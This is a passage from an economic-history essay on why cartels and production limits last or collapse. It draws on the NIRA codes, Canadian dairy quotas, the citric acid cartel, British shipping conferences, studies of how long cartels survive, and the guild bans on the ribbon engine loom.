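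Economists disagree about how much the codes achieved before this. Alexander (1994), in *The Impact of the National Industrial Recovery Act on Cartel Formation*, estimated how much of the market an industry's largest firms had to hold before its firms could collude. The threshold was 60% in 1933, disappeared in 1935 and returned at 38% in 1937. This would mean that the codes let even fragmented industries collude, and that some of the effect outlasted the law. Krepps (1997), in *Another Look At The Impact Of The National Industrial Recovery Act*, found no such change when he compared the same industries across years, and no effect of the codes on the margin between price and cost. He suggested that many of the rules were unenforceable.

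The scheme ended in May 1935, when the Supreme Court ruled for the Schechter brothers, New York poultry dealers convicted of violating their industry's code. The Court held that Congress had given the president too much power to make law, and that the federal government could not regulate the brothers' local sales as interstate commerce. The government had argued that the violations were in interstate commerce or affected it, according to the transcript in Lone Dissent's *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*. So even inside the country, the federal government lacked jurisdiction over some of the sales the scheme covered. But compliance had already collapsed in many industries a year before the ruling.

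### Railroads before and after the commission

American railroads tried to share traffic and keep their rates up in the late nineteenth century, but their agreements kept breaking down. Levenstein and Suslow report that grain brokers stored grain in Chicago until one cartel, the Joint Executive Committee, broke down again and shipping became cheaper. Ships on the Great Lakes offered another route for part of the year. In *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee*, Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013) include the lakes' seasonal opening in their analysis because it affected when New York traders built up stocks and how hard they could bargain with the railroads.

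In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railroads. The law banned one kind of private limit, pools in which railroads agreed to divide traffic or revenue, but it also required railroads to publish their rates and charge exactly those rates. This gave the government a way to act against secret discounts, which the railroads had struggled to stop themselves. Shippers also wanted protection from unequal rates, so the law was more than a publicly managed cartel.

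The Interstate Commerce Commission at first had no authority over trucks, which took more and more freight from the railroads until Congress put interstate trucking under the commission in 1935. So a government can extend a rule to a new kind of competitor, as long as that competitor operates within its territory.

### Canadian milk and the import barrier

Canada has kept limits on production since 1972 through its supply management system, which covers dairy, poultry and eggs, according to eDairyNews' *Canada defends dairy supply management ahead of CUSMA*. In dairy, the system regulates how much milk farmers produce and at what price, and it controls imports. Cheese processors usually need a plant supply quota, which entitles them to a certain volume or share of the available milk. Plants lose quota they do not use, and they can trade their quotas, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026).

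Trading quota helps with the problem of the more productive member, because a better plant can buy quota from a weaker one and grow without increasing total milk production. This is the side payment from the two-firm example, except that a government enforces the deal and keeps the total fixed.

Foreign producers cannot join this market for quotas, so Canada needs an import barrier. It lets in a set volume at a low tariff or none, and charges much more above that volume. Polzin, in *U.S.-Canada Dairy Trade Dispute*, puts the higher tariff at over 200% for most dairy products. At 200%, a foreign cheese has to cost less than a third of the Canadian price before the tariff to compete. Without the barrier, the high price that Canadian farmers get by limiting output would draw in American milk and cheese until the limit had no effect.

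Canada kept its barrier to dairy imports even when it opened other markets. Its 1989 free trade agreement with the United States largely exempted dairy, according to UW–Madison Extension's *U.S.-Canada Dairy Trade Agreements*. Later agreements let in more foreign dairy. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Is the U.S. coming for Canada’s dairy supply management?* argues that each new import quota permanently reduces domestic producers' share of the market. A 2025 law forbids Canadian negotiators from offering larger quotas.

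Much also depends on who holds the import permits. The United States says it wants to keep the system but give retailers and restaurants direct access to permits. The C.D. Howe Institute's *A Slice of the Market* predicts that retailer access would help American exporters but could disrupt Canadian cheesemaking. Permit holders also do not always use their full allowance. Global Affairs Canada's *Message to industry* (2026) introduces a mechanism for some import quotas that are less than 60% filled for three years in a row.

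### Enforcement stops at the border

An import barrier protects producers' sales at home but not their sales abroad. In 1758 the French industrial inspector Simon Clicquot-Blervache complained that guild rules made French goods too expensive to compete with foreign ones. Oil exporters have the same difficulty with quotas, because no government governs all their customers and rivals.

Limits are easiest to escape where jurisdictions are small. In the Rhineland, entrepreneurs escaped guild opposition by getting factory permits from neighbouring states. By 1782, 85% of cotton manufacturing in Normandy was in small enclaves where guilds had no power. A defector there needed to move only a short distance and could still sell to many of the same customers unless somebody blocked the goods.

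Producers outside the limit can also have a government that presses their case. In August 2026 the United States threatened 50% tariffs on a range of Canadian goods and named supply management as a key irritant in trade talks (Morrison, 2026, *Dairy farmers warn against concessions as U.S. tariff deadline looms*). Prime Minister Mark Carney said that his government was "loyal" to the system (The Canadian Press, 2026). The talks then collapsed. By November, Canada's negotiators were urging the government to make a deal soon (Kapelos, Ha and Walsh, 2026, *Canada makes case for U.S. trade deal sooner rather than later*), and the American trade representative said that one was close (Global News, 2026, *‘We are close,’ to deal with Canada, Trump’s trade representative says*). Tariffs on other goods spread the cost of the milk limit to Canadian industries that gain nothing from it, and those industries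 may be better organised than dairy consumers.

### When the better producer pays more

A ruler who enforces a limit for money may stop when somebody offers more. In the two-firm example, the high-cost partner earns 450 under the old quotas and 100 in competition with a rival whose cost is 10, so it would pay up to 350 a period to have the quotas enforced. The efficient firm would pay up to 700 to be free of them, so a ruler who sells to the highest bidder would stop enforcing them.

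With a smaller productivity gap, a government can keep in place a limit that would otherwise collapse. The efficient firm prefers competition once its cost falls below 36.25, but its partner can outbid it for the ruler's support until that cost falls to 25. The range between those costs may be wider in practice, because an established guild can pay at once, while a newcomer would have to pay from profits it hasn't earned yet. A ruler can also want things other than money, such as the votes of dairy farmers.

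Some rulers did lose interest in guilds. In England and the Low Countries, parliaments restricted the sale of privileges, and governments learned to raise money through general taxes and public borrowing. Towns competed with each other, and wealthy people outside the guilds objected to their monopolies. Ogilvie notes that historians still debate how much each of these factors mattered. Elsewhere the bargain lasted longer. Austria and many German states did not abolish their guilds until the 1860s or later. France abolished its guilds in 1791, after its revolution, and then imposed abolition on countries it conquered, where the guilds had lost the rulers who protected them.

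## The case that members can enforce limits themselves

Most modern cartels cannot ask a government to enforce their quotas, because cartels are illegal in most places where their members sell. Some last for years anyway, and economists who have studied their records often attribute this to organisation. Every member is tempted to cheat, so temptation alone cannot explain why one agreement lasts and another fails. On this view, survival depends more on how well members track each other's sales, compensate each other when someone sells too much, and handle newcomers. Levenstein and Suslow argue in their survey that members of successful cartels much prefer this kind of monitoring to price wars, which cost all of them money. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), they tested the idea on 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or the European Union since 1990.

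### Counting sales and settling up

The tightest arrangement is a joint sales agency, a single office that sells all the members' output, sets the price, divides the orders by quota and passes on the money. Members then have no customers of their own to tempt with secret discounts. Between the world wars, the American company Alcoa and a group of European aluminium producers sold to Japan through a single distributor, which Alcoa's Canadian subsidiary controlled. Levenstein and Suslow found no joint sales agency among their 81 cartels, and they suggest that the authorities would notice one quickly.

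The citric acid cartel operated with just a secretary and a telephone. Four producers met at a Basel hotel in March 1991, after the European price of the acid, which is used in detergents and other products, had fallen by about 45% in five years. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5 December 2001* (2001), they based each company's quota on its average sales over the previous three years and soon converted these quotas to percentages. The German company Haarmann & Reimer got 32%, Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) 26.3%, Jungbunzlauer 23% and Roche 13.7%. The other 5% went to Cerestar Bioproducts, a smaller company that probably did not know about it yet.

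By the seventh of each month, every member reported its sales in Europe, North America and the rest of the world to the secretary of a Roche executive in Basel. Her office compiled the figures and phoned them back to the members, company by company. Nobody audited the figures, but the companies also belonged to a trade association that reported total sales, and the cartel made up so much of that total that a false figure would have been noticeable.

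Other cartels brought in outsiders to check. Makers of pre-insulated pipes had their auditors certify how much pipe they sold each year, and exchanged the certificates. Most members of a cartonboard producers' group sent regular reports on orders, output, sales and capacity use to Fides, a Zurich trust company, which returned only the totals. A producer that knows the total and its own sales can work out whether its share is falling, but not which producers are gaining.

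An audit can show who has sold too much but does not undo the sale, so the citric acid producers also had a compensation rule. A company that exceeded its quota one year had to buy the excess the next year from companies that had fallen short. Suppose the four weavers, who make cloth for 6 coins a piece and sell it for 10, had the same rule. A weaver who sells ten pieces too many earns an extra 40 coins. Next time he has to buy ten pieces from a neighbour at 10 coins instead of making them for 6, so he loses the 40 coins. If better looms had cut his cost to 3, he would gain 70 coins and then lose 70. The rule cancels the profit from overselling whatever his costs are, but only if he stays in the agreement, and a weaver who would be better off without any agreement has no reason to stay.

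By the end of 1991 Haarmann & Reimer was supposed to buy 7,000 tons of acid from ADM, but it was reluctant to. The Roche executive who chaired the meetings told it that refusing would destroy the trust the cartel depended on. Haarmann & Reimer bought most of the acid in the second half of 1992. It later argued that the purchases came to less than 2% of its yearly sales, and Jungbunzlauer denied that a compensation system had existed. The European Commission rejected both arguments, though it accepted that members haggled over the amounts and did not make up for every ton.

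For a while the cartel worked well. The European price rose by 40% in 14 months, although demand was also growing by at least 9% a year. Stigler had thought large buyers the most likely to tempt a member to cheat, and the cartel planned for this problem by allowing its five largest customers discounts of up to 3%. From 1993 it held separate meetings for "Masters", who set policy, and "Sherpas", the sales managers, who dealt with particular customers and complaints. Levenstein and Suslow describe such hierarchies as common in successful cartels.

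### Restraint without quotas

American sugar refiners tried to restrain competition without setting quotas. Genesove and Mullin explain in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* that the refiners' trade association wrote and enforced a code of ethics but never fixed prices, output or market shares. The code's trade rules made price cuts easier to detect and so easier for rivals to match, as with the price filings under the steel code. The association also helped settle disputes, and Levenstein and Suslow compare its procedures to those of a court.

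A trade association has less power over its members than a company's head office has over its branches, as Genesove and Mullin point out, and it is less able to audit them. The government sued the Sugar Institute, and the case reached the Supreme Court in 1936. Open prices also address only secret price cuts. A refiner with a much cheaper process could cut its price openly, and its rivals would lose money by matching it.

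### Compensation and retaliation in 81 cartels

Levenstein and Suslow estimated how each practice related to a cartel's risk of breaking up in a given year. They separated break-ups caused by the authorities from what they call natural death, in which members quarrel, cheat, lose out to newcomers or confess voluntarily. A hazard ratio of 0.5 means cartels with the practice had half the risk of otherwise similar cartels without it, and a ratio of 2 means twice the risk.

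| Practice | Share of the 81 cartels | Hazard ratio, natural death | Hazard ratio, action by the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for sales off quota | 33% | 0.14 | not estimated |
| Retaliation after cheating | 19% | 4.11 | 0.39 |
| Active trade association | 31% | 0.22 | 2.52 |
| Assigned shares, regions or customers | 80% | 0.59 (not significant) | 0.23 |
| Action against outsiders | 36% | 2.24 (not significant) | not estimated |

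Cartels with a compensation scheme had about a seventh of the risk of natural death of cartels without one, and retaliation was associated with about four times the risk. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 32 natural deaths. The paper's test statistics imply 95% ranges for the risk ratios of about 0.03 to 0.6 for compensation and 1.2 to 14 for retaliation.

The figure for compensation probably overstates its effect. If a cartel used a practice at any time, the study counts it as having used the practice all along. A cartel that lasts fifteen years has more chances to set up a compensation scheme than one that falls apart in its first year, so some of the schemes may be a result of survival. Levenstein and Suslow also suggest that members need a good deal of trust to set one up, and trust would help a cartel last with or without a scheme.

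The same counting rule should also make retaliation look protective, since a long-lived cartel has more occasions to retaliate. The estimate is strongly in the opposite direction, so retaliation and collapse probably do go together, but this link is less certain than the one for compensation. Among the 57 cartels with data on industry concentration, the ratio for retaliation falls to 2.47 and is no longer significant, while the ratio for compensation barely changes.

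This doesn't show that retaliation breaks cartels up. Nearly all the cartels relied on the threat of retaliation, and a threat that works never has to be carried out, so the 19% that did retaliate were mostly cartels in which the threat had already failed. In a well-known 1984 model by Edward Green and Robert Porter, price wars are even a sign that the agreement is working. Members cannot see each other's output, so they start a price war whenever the price drops unexpectedly, and later return to restraint. Fear of these price wars deters members from cheating, and the agreement survives them.

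The cases in the study look more like disputes over the terms. When the pipe maker Løgstør refused what the industry leader, ABB, proposed, prices in major markets fell by 20%. The producers kept meeting, though for a time only in twos and threes. A price war loses the producers money and goodwill, so it may well do some damage, but on this evidence it is more a symptom of disagreement than the cause of collapse. A member whose costs have fallen has a reason to dispute the terms even if it has never cheated. A compensation scheme brings everyone back to the old quotas, which are what this member objects to.

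Trade associations help members settle such disputes, but they also leave records. Cartels that relied on one had about a fifth of other cartels' risk of breaking up on their own, but two and a half times their risk of being caught. Members of a legal agreement would not have to worry about being caught, so they could use more visible tools, including a joint sales agency.

### Shutting newcomers out or letting them in

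About a third of the 81 cartels took deliberate action against outsiders. Makers of organic peroxides agreed on which of them would buy which competitor. Members of the electrical carbon cartel refused to sell graphite to an East German company that had entered the world market after reunification, and they offered all of its customers lower prices. Investigators accused two other cartels, in steel beams and graphite electrodes, of keeping technical information from outsiders.

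Levenstein and Suslow write that such tactics made break-up somewhat less likely, but their estimates do not support this. All the hazard ratios they report for natural death are above one, and most are too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. Cartels fight outsiders when outsiders are a threat, so the ratios may mainly reflect how serious the threat was.

Members can also give the newcomer a quota. The citric acid producers approached Cerestar in November 1991 and explained the cartel to it the following February, and by May it was attending their meetings. It formally received the 5% quota they had already set aside. A newcomer that joins stops undercutting the price, but the others have to make room for it, which is easiest when the market is growing.

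British shipping lines left a fuller record of this choice because their cartels were legal. The lines on a route formed a "conference", which fixed freight rates and sailings and divided up the cargo. *Entry and Predation* (Scott Morton, 1996) studies three conferences between 1879 and 1929, on the routes from Britain to South Africa, India and the Far East. Cheating was hard because a line could not add a ship to a route in secret. Many lines also paid about half their freight revenue into a pool and got back a fixed share of the pool, so a line that took business from the others kept only about half of the extra revenue.

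The conferences used a deferred rebate to keep customers. A merchant who used only conference ships for six months earned back about 10% of what he had paid, but he received the money only if he stayed loyal for another six to nine months. If he switched to a newcomer, he lost 10% of roughly a year's freight.

Scott Morton found 47 attempts to enter these routes, and the conferences responded to 14 of them with a price war. A typical war halved the rates to the ports the newcomer served and lasted about three months, although one lasted two days and another a year. Six of the 14 newcomers gave up, and the conferences admitted the other eight. Of the 33 newcomers they did not fight, the conferences admitted 28. Four left after deals in which each side kept out of the other's territory, and the outcome of the last is unclear.

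A line's age made the biggest difference to whether the conferences fought it. They fought eight of the 14 lines that were less than five years old, but only six of the 33 older ones. After allowing for size and trade conditions, a young line was about 36 percentage points more likely to face a price war. Lines with large fleets also tended to avoid one. Eventually 32 of the 33 older lines got into a conference, but only four of the 14 young ones.

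These results fit what economists call the "long purse" theory, in which a group starts a price war when it expects the newcomer to run out of money first. If the newcomer turns out to have more money than expected, the group stops fighting and lets it in. Scott Morton did not have the companies' accounts, so she used age and fleet size as proxies for cash, though they may also reflect connections. Podolny and Scott Morton (1999), in *Social Status, Entry and Predation*, found that the conferences were 40% less likely to prey on a newcomer whose owner had high social status.

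Some price wars seem to have been planned, since rates recovered within weeks although no line had left. If rates had fallen only because a new line added ships, they would probably have stayed low while those ships remained. When the Austrian Lloyd line entered the Bombay trade in 1881, the rate dropped from 20 rupees to 5, then returned to 20 while Austrian Lloyd was still there. In July 1903, the members of the Bombay conference privately agreed to quote very low rates for the Persian Gulf, with the idea of "specially punishing Strick", a rival shipowner.

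### When the newcomer is not weak

The shipping conferences show that members can protect a limit for decades, but they did so mostly by beating newcomers who were short of money and making room for the rest. A price war can defeat a more productive rival that has no reserves, but it is much less effective against one that can make money at the price the members set to ruin it.

The citric acid cartel's price increases helped to draw in Chinese acid, which was generally of lower quality but cheap. Imports into the European Community more than doubled between 1991 and 1992, and by 1994 they had nearly a quarter of the market. The cartel's members sent representatives to China to threaten a trade complaint, with no visible effect on prices. They also drew up a "Serbia List" of customers lost to the Chinese and assigned each one to a member to win back at whatever price was necessary.

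None of this stopped the group's share of world sales from falling, from around 70% in 1991 to 52% in 1994. The quotas were shares of the members' combined sales, not of the world market, so every member could meet its quota while the group lost ground. The others accused Jungbunzlauer of undercutting them, and at a last meeting in May 1995 they told it that the agreement was over unless it repaired the damage. American investigators raided ADM the following month. The imports and the cheating each made the other worse, and the European Commission does not say whether either alone would have ended the agreement.

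Better technology also damaged the international methionine cartel. Monsanto entered with a new liquid version, refused to join and kept growing, until the cartel had little effect on the price. One member, the French company Rhône-Poulenc, then confessed to the authorities in return for lenient treatment. It did not report a second cartel, in methylglucamine, where it and one other company controlled the whole world market. Levenstein and Suslow attribute this choice to profit, since only the second cartel was still worth protecting.

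Newcomers can undermine an agreement even without better technology if enough of them can enter. Nineteenth-century American salt makers repeatedly agreed to restrain competition, but entry was easy and the agreements collapsed within a year or two. Driving out one newcomer, or giving it a quota, achieves little when the restored price attracts the next. *Mass Production Conquers the Pool* (Levenstein 1995) compares salt with two related markets, bromine and bleach. It finds that a national distributor selling for many producers could help them collude, but that distributors with established reputations had also made it easier for small producers to enter. Mass producers such as the chemical company Dow joined these joint selling arrangements and kept improving their methods as members. They eventually took over their own distribution to escape the limits on output and deal with customers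 directly.

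## How long such agreements last and what ends them

American salt makers rarely kept an agreement going for more than a year or two, while some British shipping conferences lasted about half a century. Economists have studied samples of dozens of cartels to find out how long they typically last. Their estimates differ, partly because they selected the cartels in different ways.

| Cartels | Why they are in the sample | Average life | Spread |
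|---|---|---|---|
| Several studies of many cartels each | Prosecutors caught them, or they were legal and left records | 3.7 to 10 years, depending on the study | From under a year to 29 years |
| 50 cartel episodes in 19 industries | Researchers had written good case studies of them | 14 years | Median 6, standard deviation 19.6 |
| 81 international cartels | Convicted in the United States or European Union since 1990 | 8.1 years | Median 7, standard deviation 5.8 |
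| 120 Brazilian cartels | The competition authority punished them between 1999 and 2022 | 4 years | About 20% under three months, longest about 20 years |

The first two rows come from Levenstein and Suslow's 2006 review, and the third from the later study in which they also examined compensation and retaliation. The last comes from *How Long Do Cartels Last in Developing Countries?* (2025), which covers every cartel the Brazilian authority had punished up to then.

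The 2006 review puts the overall average at about five years, but many agreements collapse within a year, many others last between five and ten years, and some last for decades. The 50 episodes in the case studies lasted 14 years on average, but ten famous, long-lived ones, in diamonds, ocean shipping, Swedish beer, South African cement and American parcel delivery, account for about 61% of all the years. The other 40 lasted just under seven years on average.

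The averages also depend on when a researcher decides that a cartel has ended. Paul Eckbo, who studied international cartels in the 1970s, counted three coffee cartels that began in 1957, 1958 and 1959 and lasted one, one and three years. Their average life is less than two years, but someone who treated them as one agreement with two interruptions would get five. Members may also disagree about whether their cartel has ended. Two producers in the organic peroxides cartel, which began in 1971, thought that a period of tension around 1992 had ended one cartel and started another, while a third thought the same cartel had continued through this period.

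War further complicates estimates of how long cartels last. The 71 international cartels in Suslow's own sample, from the years between the world wars, lasted an average of 8.3 years. The 28 that the Second World War did not cut short lasted an average of 3.7 years, the lowest figure in the table. The other 43 had already lasted more than 11 years on average, so leaving them out removes most of the stable cartels.

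Five to eight years is not obviously short for a business arrangement. Of the firms that entered American industries between 1963 and 1982, about 62% had left within five years and about 20% remained after ten. Of the 81 convicted cartels, 30% lasted less than five years and 23% lasted more than ten.

However, a long-lasting agreement may not have had much effect. Among the cartels that American exporters could legally form for foreign sales, those that sold through a common agency had a median life of about 4.5 years, compared with 7.4 years for those whose members shipped separately. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that many in the second group were not fixing prices, and so did not face the same threats. But Eckbo found that cartels able to raise prices far above cost lasted longer than the others, with lifespans of 5 years versus 3.1 in one sample and 8 versus 2.7 in another. Duration is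 probably a rough guide to how well cartels work, but a poor one for any single case.

### Cheating, bargaining and entry

Levenstein and Suslow's review also compares what researchers thought had ended the cartels. James Griffin's sample covers 1888 to 1984.

| Sample | Cheating and disagreement | Entry and substitutes | War, politics or the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, 23 cartels | 44% | 26% | 30% |
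| Eckbo, 29 cartels with less information | 59% | 41% | None |
| Griffin, 54 cartels | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Suslow, 71 cartels | 24% | 15% | 61% |
| Case studies, 50 episodes | Cheating under 10%, bargaining about 25% | Just over a third | About 25% |

Internal conflict appears to be the main danger in Eckbo's samples, while in the case studies entry is the most common cause of collapse and cheating the least common. Much of this difference arises because the larger samples count secret cheating together with open disagreement over shares. Case-study researchers could often tell the two apart by reading the members' records, and they blamed cheating for only three of the 50 episodes. Together, cheating and bargaining account for about 30% of the case-study episodes, close to Griffin's figure and a little above Suslow's.

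The line between entry and bargaining is no clearer. When a cartel invited a newcomer to join and the members then failed to agree on new quotas, Levenstein and Suslow counted this as a bargaining problem, although it would not have arisen without the newcomer. Griffin allowed more than one cause for a cartel's end, so his row adds up to more than 100%. He also grouped reorganisations of cartels with wars and government action, and some of the reorganisations may have been bargaining failures too. If a low-cost producer enters a market and asks for a quarter of it, and the old members start undercutting one another while they argue, one researcher could reasonably call this entry, another bargaining and a third cheating.

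Legal action can hide the economic cause altogether. The authorities helped end 66 of the 81 convicted cartels, including 17 in which a member confessed in return for leniency. Of the remaining 15, seven ended mainly because outside supply was growing, after an average of 6.4 years, and six because of cheating, after an average of 7.7 years. The cause of the other two is unknown.

Some of the confessions had commercial motives. Shell reported the wax cartel to the European Commission in March 2005, a month after members had failed to agree on prices at a meeting in Hamburg. A member of the laminated tubes cartel confessed because it wanted to sell in the United States, which the agreement prohibited. Like the UAE in OPEC+, it had come to want more than its agreed share, but the figures list it only as a leniency applicant.

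The study of the 81 cartels also tested the theory's prediction that impatient members break agreements. In years when at least one member's income did not cover its interest payments, a cartel had about 3.4 times the usual risk of breaking up without the authorities forcing it to. Ordinary changes in market interest rates had no visible effect. This roughly fits the example of two equal firms, which would keep their quotas at any interest rate up to 89%, because a firm close to bankruptcy can be far more impatient than even that rate implies.

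There was less support for the textbook prediction that each extra member makes an agreement harder to sustain. The number of members had no clear effect on the risk of break-up. In an older American sample, 64% of cartels with more than ten members lasted at least six years, compared with 52% of smaller ones. Large cartels often had help from a trade association, which may have offset the greater temptation to cheat.

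### Whether old agreements get safer

A cartel's hazard, the risk that it ends in a given year if it has lasted until then, can fall over time as members learn to settle disputes and monitor one another. It can also rise as outsiders respond to the high price.

In some industries, though not all, cartels lasted longer after earlier attempts. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before they formed a working cartel in 1894. Their next cartel, formed in 1906, lasted 50 years, and the historian Torbjörn Lundqvist credits both the lessons of earlier failures and a stronger trade association. Copper producers formed five cartels from 1888, which lasted 2, 4, 6, 4 and 19 years. Sugar cartels showed no such pattern. Two statistical studies in the review, one of them Suslow's, found that cartels tended to last longer when their members had colluded before, although Suslow's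 result was weak.

However, the review also reports that a single agreement becomes more likely to dissolve as it ages. A cartel in its tenth year was 28 to 48% more likely to dissolve than one in its fifth. This and the earlier result can both be true if experience helps members write a better agreement next time, while each agreement attracts more competition as it ages.

Among the 81 convicted cartels, the risk of ending appears to rise even more steeply with age, but this mostly reflects when the authorities caught them. If 30% ended in their first five years and 23% lasted more than ten, the risk was about 7% a year in the first five years and 20% a year in the next five. The sample included only cartels that had ended, so the risk had to rise eventually, and very short cartels were less likely to be included.

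### What convictions do to the averages

Prosecution distorts estimates of the average cartel's lifespan in two opposite ways. Long-lived cartels have more years to get caught, so they are overrepresented among convictions, which raises the average. But getting caught also ends cartels that might have continued, which lowers it.

The average duration of convicted cartels can be a misleading guide to how long cartels would last if left alone. Suppose half would last two years and half would last ten, an average of six, and each year the authorities catch one in ten of those still running. They will catch about 19% of the short-lived cartels and 65% of the long-lived ones, so long-lived cartels will make up over three quarters of the convictions. Yet the convicted cartels will have lasted only about 3.9 years on average, because the authorities stopped most of the long-lived ones early. With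 other numbers, the average could be too high.

*Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) cites work by Harrington and Wei that adjusts for this problem and estimates that cartels convicted in the United States lasted 5.3 to 6.8 years on average. Nobody has made the same adjustment to Levenstein and Suslow's 8.1-year average for the 81 international cartels, which they think may be too high because short-lived cartels can vanish without attracting attention.

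Changes in enforcement also distort the average. Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang argue that a crackdown breaks up the least stable cartels first, so the ones that authorities discover afterwards are older. Levenstein and Suslow saw this pattern after the United States and Europe became stricter in the mid-1990s. Cartels that ended after 1998 had lasted longer than those that ended between 1995 and 1998. This may help explain why their estimates of average duration rose as convictions accumulated, from about 5.4 years in an early sample of 42 cartels to just under six years in a sample of 52 (Levenstein and Suslow 2004, *International Cartels Then and Now*) and 8.1 years in the later sample of 81. The increase therefore doesn't show that cartels had become more stable.

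### Cartels that had no reason to hide

Finland allowed cartels until the early 1990s, so prosecutors did not break them up. It also kept a public register of them, which Hyytinen and colleagues used to study 193 manufacturing industries from 1951 to 1990. For about four fifths of the industry-years, the register does not show whether there was a cartel. They therefore used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that estimates how often industries switched between having a cartel and not having one, even with these gaps.

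In one model, an industry with a cartel had an estimated 88% chance of still having one the next year. If the chance of surviving each year is p, the expected life is 1/(1 − p) years, or about 8.5 years using the unrounded estimate. At that rate, about half of all cartels would reach five years and 8% would reach twenty. The result is sensitive to small changes in p. A second version of the model, which used only the passage of time to explain the changes, gave a 94% chance, which would double the expected life to about 17 years.

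Finnish cartels could in theory go to court to enforce their agreements, but seem to have done so very rarely. The lower estimate suggests that about one in eight broke up each year even without prosecution. That makes them somewhat more durable than the adjusted American figures suggest, but far from permanent. Many of the breaks were temporary, though. An industry without a cartel had about a one in four chance of forming one in the next year, and by the end of the 1980s nearly all of Finnish manufacturing had cartels. These cartels probably had some effect, because industries more likely to have one also had higher margins between price and cost.

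The model treats each industry as a single market, so a new cartel could hide the end of an old one. When Hyytinen and colleagues used only industries with one known cartel, their results barely changed.

Austrian cartels had stronger legal support. Members registered their contracts with a court and could sue anyone who broke them. *Registered cartels in Austria* (Fink, Schmidt-Dengler and colleagues, 2017) covers 80 agreements between competitors and reports an average life of 14.3 years and a median of 15.5. The true figures are higher, because the count starts in 1976 at the earliest, although most of these cartels first registered in the 1950s, and stops in 2006, when the register closed.

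Austrian law banned penalties for leaving a cartel and limited the notice period to six months, so a member that had become much more productive could have left fairly quickly. Either few members wanted to leave, or the others adjusted the terms to keep them. The contracts do not show which, and a cartel could also remain on the register after its members had stopped following its rules.

The ten Austrian cartels that relied on quotas alone lasted an average of 9.2 years, with a median of 5.8, while the seven that only fixed prices averaged 16.8 years. Fink and colleagues suggest that the unions and business groups that reviewed applications may have been more suspicious of quotas and approved them for shorter periods. The difference therefore may not mean that output limits are especially fragile.

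In *Legal and illegal cartels in Germany between 1958 and 2004*, Haucap, Heimeshoff and Schultz found that legal cartels tended to last longer than illegal ones and to have more members. Legality may not fully explain these differences, because the authorities chose which cartels to authorise and the illegal sample contains only cartels they detected.

### The missing measure of productivity

None of these averages accounts for how much more cheaply an outsider or a departing member could produce. Griffin comes closest to doing so. He judged technological change decisive in ending four of his 54 cartels (rubber, zinc, sulphur and nitrate), although a table in the review implies five. Four in 54 is about 7%, which probably underestimates how often better producers end cartels, because a newcomer with a better method would often be classified as entry, and a better product from another industry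 as a substitute, rather than as technological change. But many newcomers are no more productive than the members and just take advantage of the high price.

Levenstein and Suslow cite an argument that established firms in a cartel adopt inventions more slowly than newcomers do. If so, outsiders enter with good methods that the members have left unused. But new technology does not always break an agreement. The American oil industry changed its methods during the cartels of the 1870s without disrupting them. Differences in cost among members also seem to matter, since Eckbo and Griffin both found that cartels were more successful at raising prices when their members had similar costs.

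An average life of five or eight years includes both cartels that never faced a better producer and cartels that faced one almost at once. How long a limit survives a more productive defector would have to be measured from when that defector appears. In the citric acid cartel, about three years passed between the surge in Chinese imports and the members' threat to end the agreement.

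## Guild limits and the loom that wove many ribbons at once

German ribbon weavers resisted a better method for much longer than the citric acid makers did. The engine loom, which wove many ribbons at once, reached Basel, on the German border, in 1667, and Saxony still banned it in 1764. By then Basel led Europe in making silk ribbons.

On an ordinary loom, a weaver made one ribbon at a time. He passed a shuttle carrying the cross thread between the lengthwise threads, then swung a frame called the batten to beat the cross thread into place. The engine loom, or ribbon mill, held many narrow sets of lengthwise threads side by side, and its batten carried a shuttle for each, so one movement sent all the shuttles across. Burghartz, in *Aufbruch in den Kapitalismus*, a history of Basel's economy from 1670 to 1810, writes that it could weave up to 16 ribbons at once. One workshop near Milan had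 thirty looms that each wove 24. On some versions, a boy who had never learned to weave could drive the machine from below. The Basel Historical Museum owns a wooden one from 1776, two metres high and 2.4 metres wide, of the kind that cottage weavers used in the countryside.

Silk yarn was expensive, so the cost of a ribbon fell by much less than the labour that went into it. If weaving made up a tenth of a ribbon's cost, and one weaver could now make 16 ribbons in the time that one used to take, the cost of each ribbon would drop by about 9.4%, before paying for the loom. In the earlier example of two firms with equal quotas, a cut of this size is just enough to stop the more efficient firm from gaining from the agreement.

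### A century of bans

The oldest story about the loom is also the least reliable. A book printed in Venice in 1636 repeats a Danzig man's claim that he had seen a machine in Danzig some fifty years earlier that wove four to six pieces at once. The town council supposedly feared that the machine would turn workers into beggars, so it suppressed the invention and had the inventor secretly strangled or drowned. Because the account is late and secondhand, it is best read as a tale.

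The evidence from the 1620s is firmer. Weavers in Leiden rioted around 1621 over a machine that let one worker easily outproduce several, and the magistrates eventually banned it. In August 1623 the States-General, the assembly of the Dutch Republic, restricted ribbon mills because it believed they had ruined thousands of workers. It renewed the restrictions in 1639 and 1648 and seems to have eased them slightly in 1661. According to Burghartz, the Dutch also strictly forbade exporting the loom.

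Leiden's case suggests that guilds alone don't explain such bans. Ogilvie reports that Leiden, unlike other Dutch cities, limited its textile guilds or banned them altogether. Its magistrates acted against the loom after a riot, which weavers could organise without a guild.

Neighbouring territories followed. The Spanish Netherlands banned the looms in December 1664, when smugglers were already bringing in goods made on them in Vianen and Culemborg, two towns to the north. Cologne banned them in 1676. The councils of Cologne and Augsburg then pressed for a ban across the Holy Roman Empire, presumably because a town that acted alone still had to compete with ribbons made on the looms elsewhere. The emperor issued a decree in January 1685, and a later emperor, Charles VI, renewed it in February 1719 after Augsburg's braid makers lobbied him. Saxony added its own ban in 1720. Hamburg's council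 reportedly ordered the public burning of a loom.

The imperial decree also banned the sale of goods made on the looms. Ogilvie draws partly on Pfister's study of the engine loom, *Craft guilds and technological change* (2008), for her statement that most European governments shut out such ribbons. She elsewhere counts Pfister among the defenders of guilds.

### Riot and a £100 bond in London

London weavers tried to get rid of engine looms by destroying them. The unrest began around Moorfields on the night of Sunday 8 August 1675 and spread over the next four days as far as Westminster and Southwark. A historian quoted in Philobiblon's *The early industrial revolution* counts at least 85 engine looms destroyed, belonging to 24 owners.

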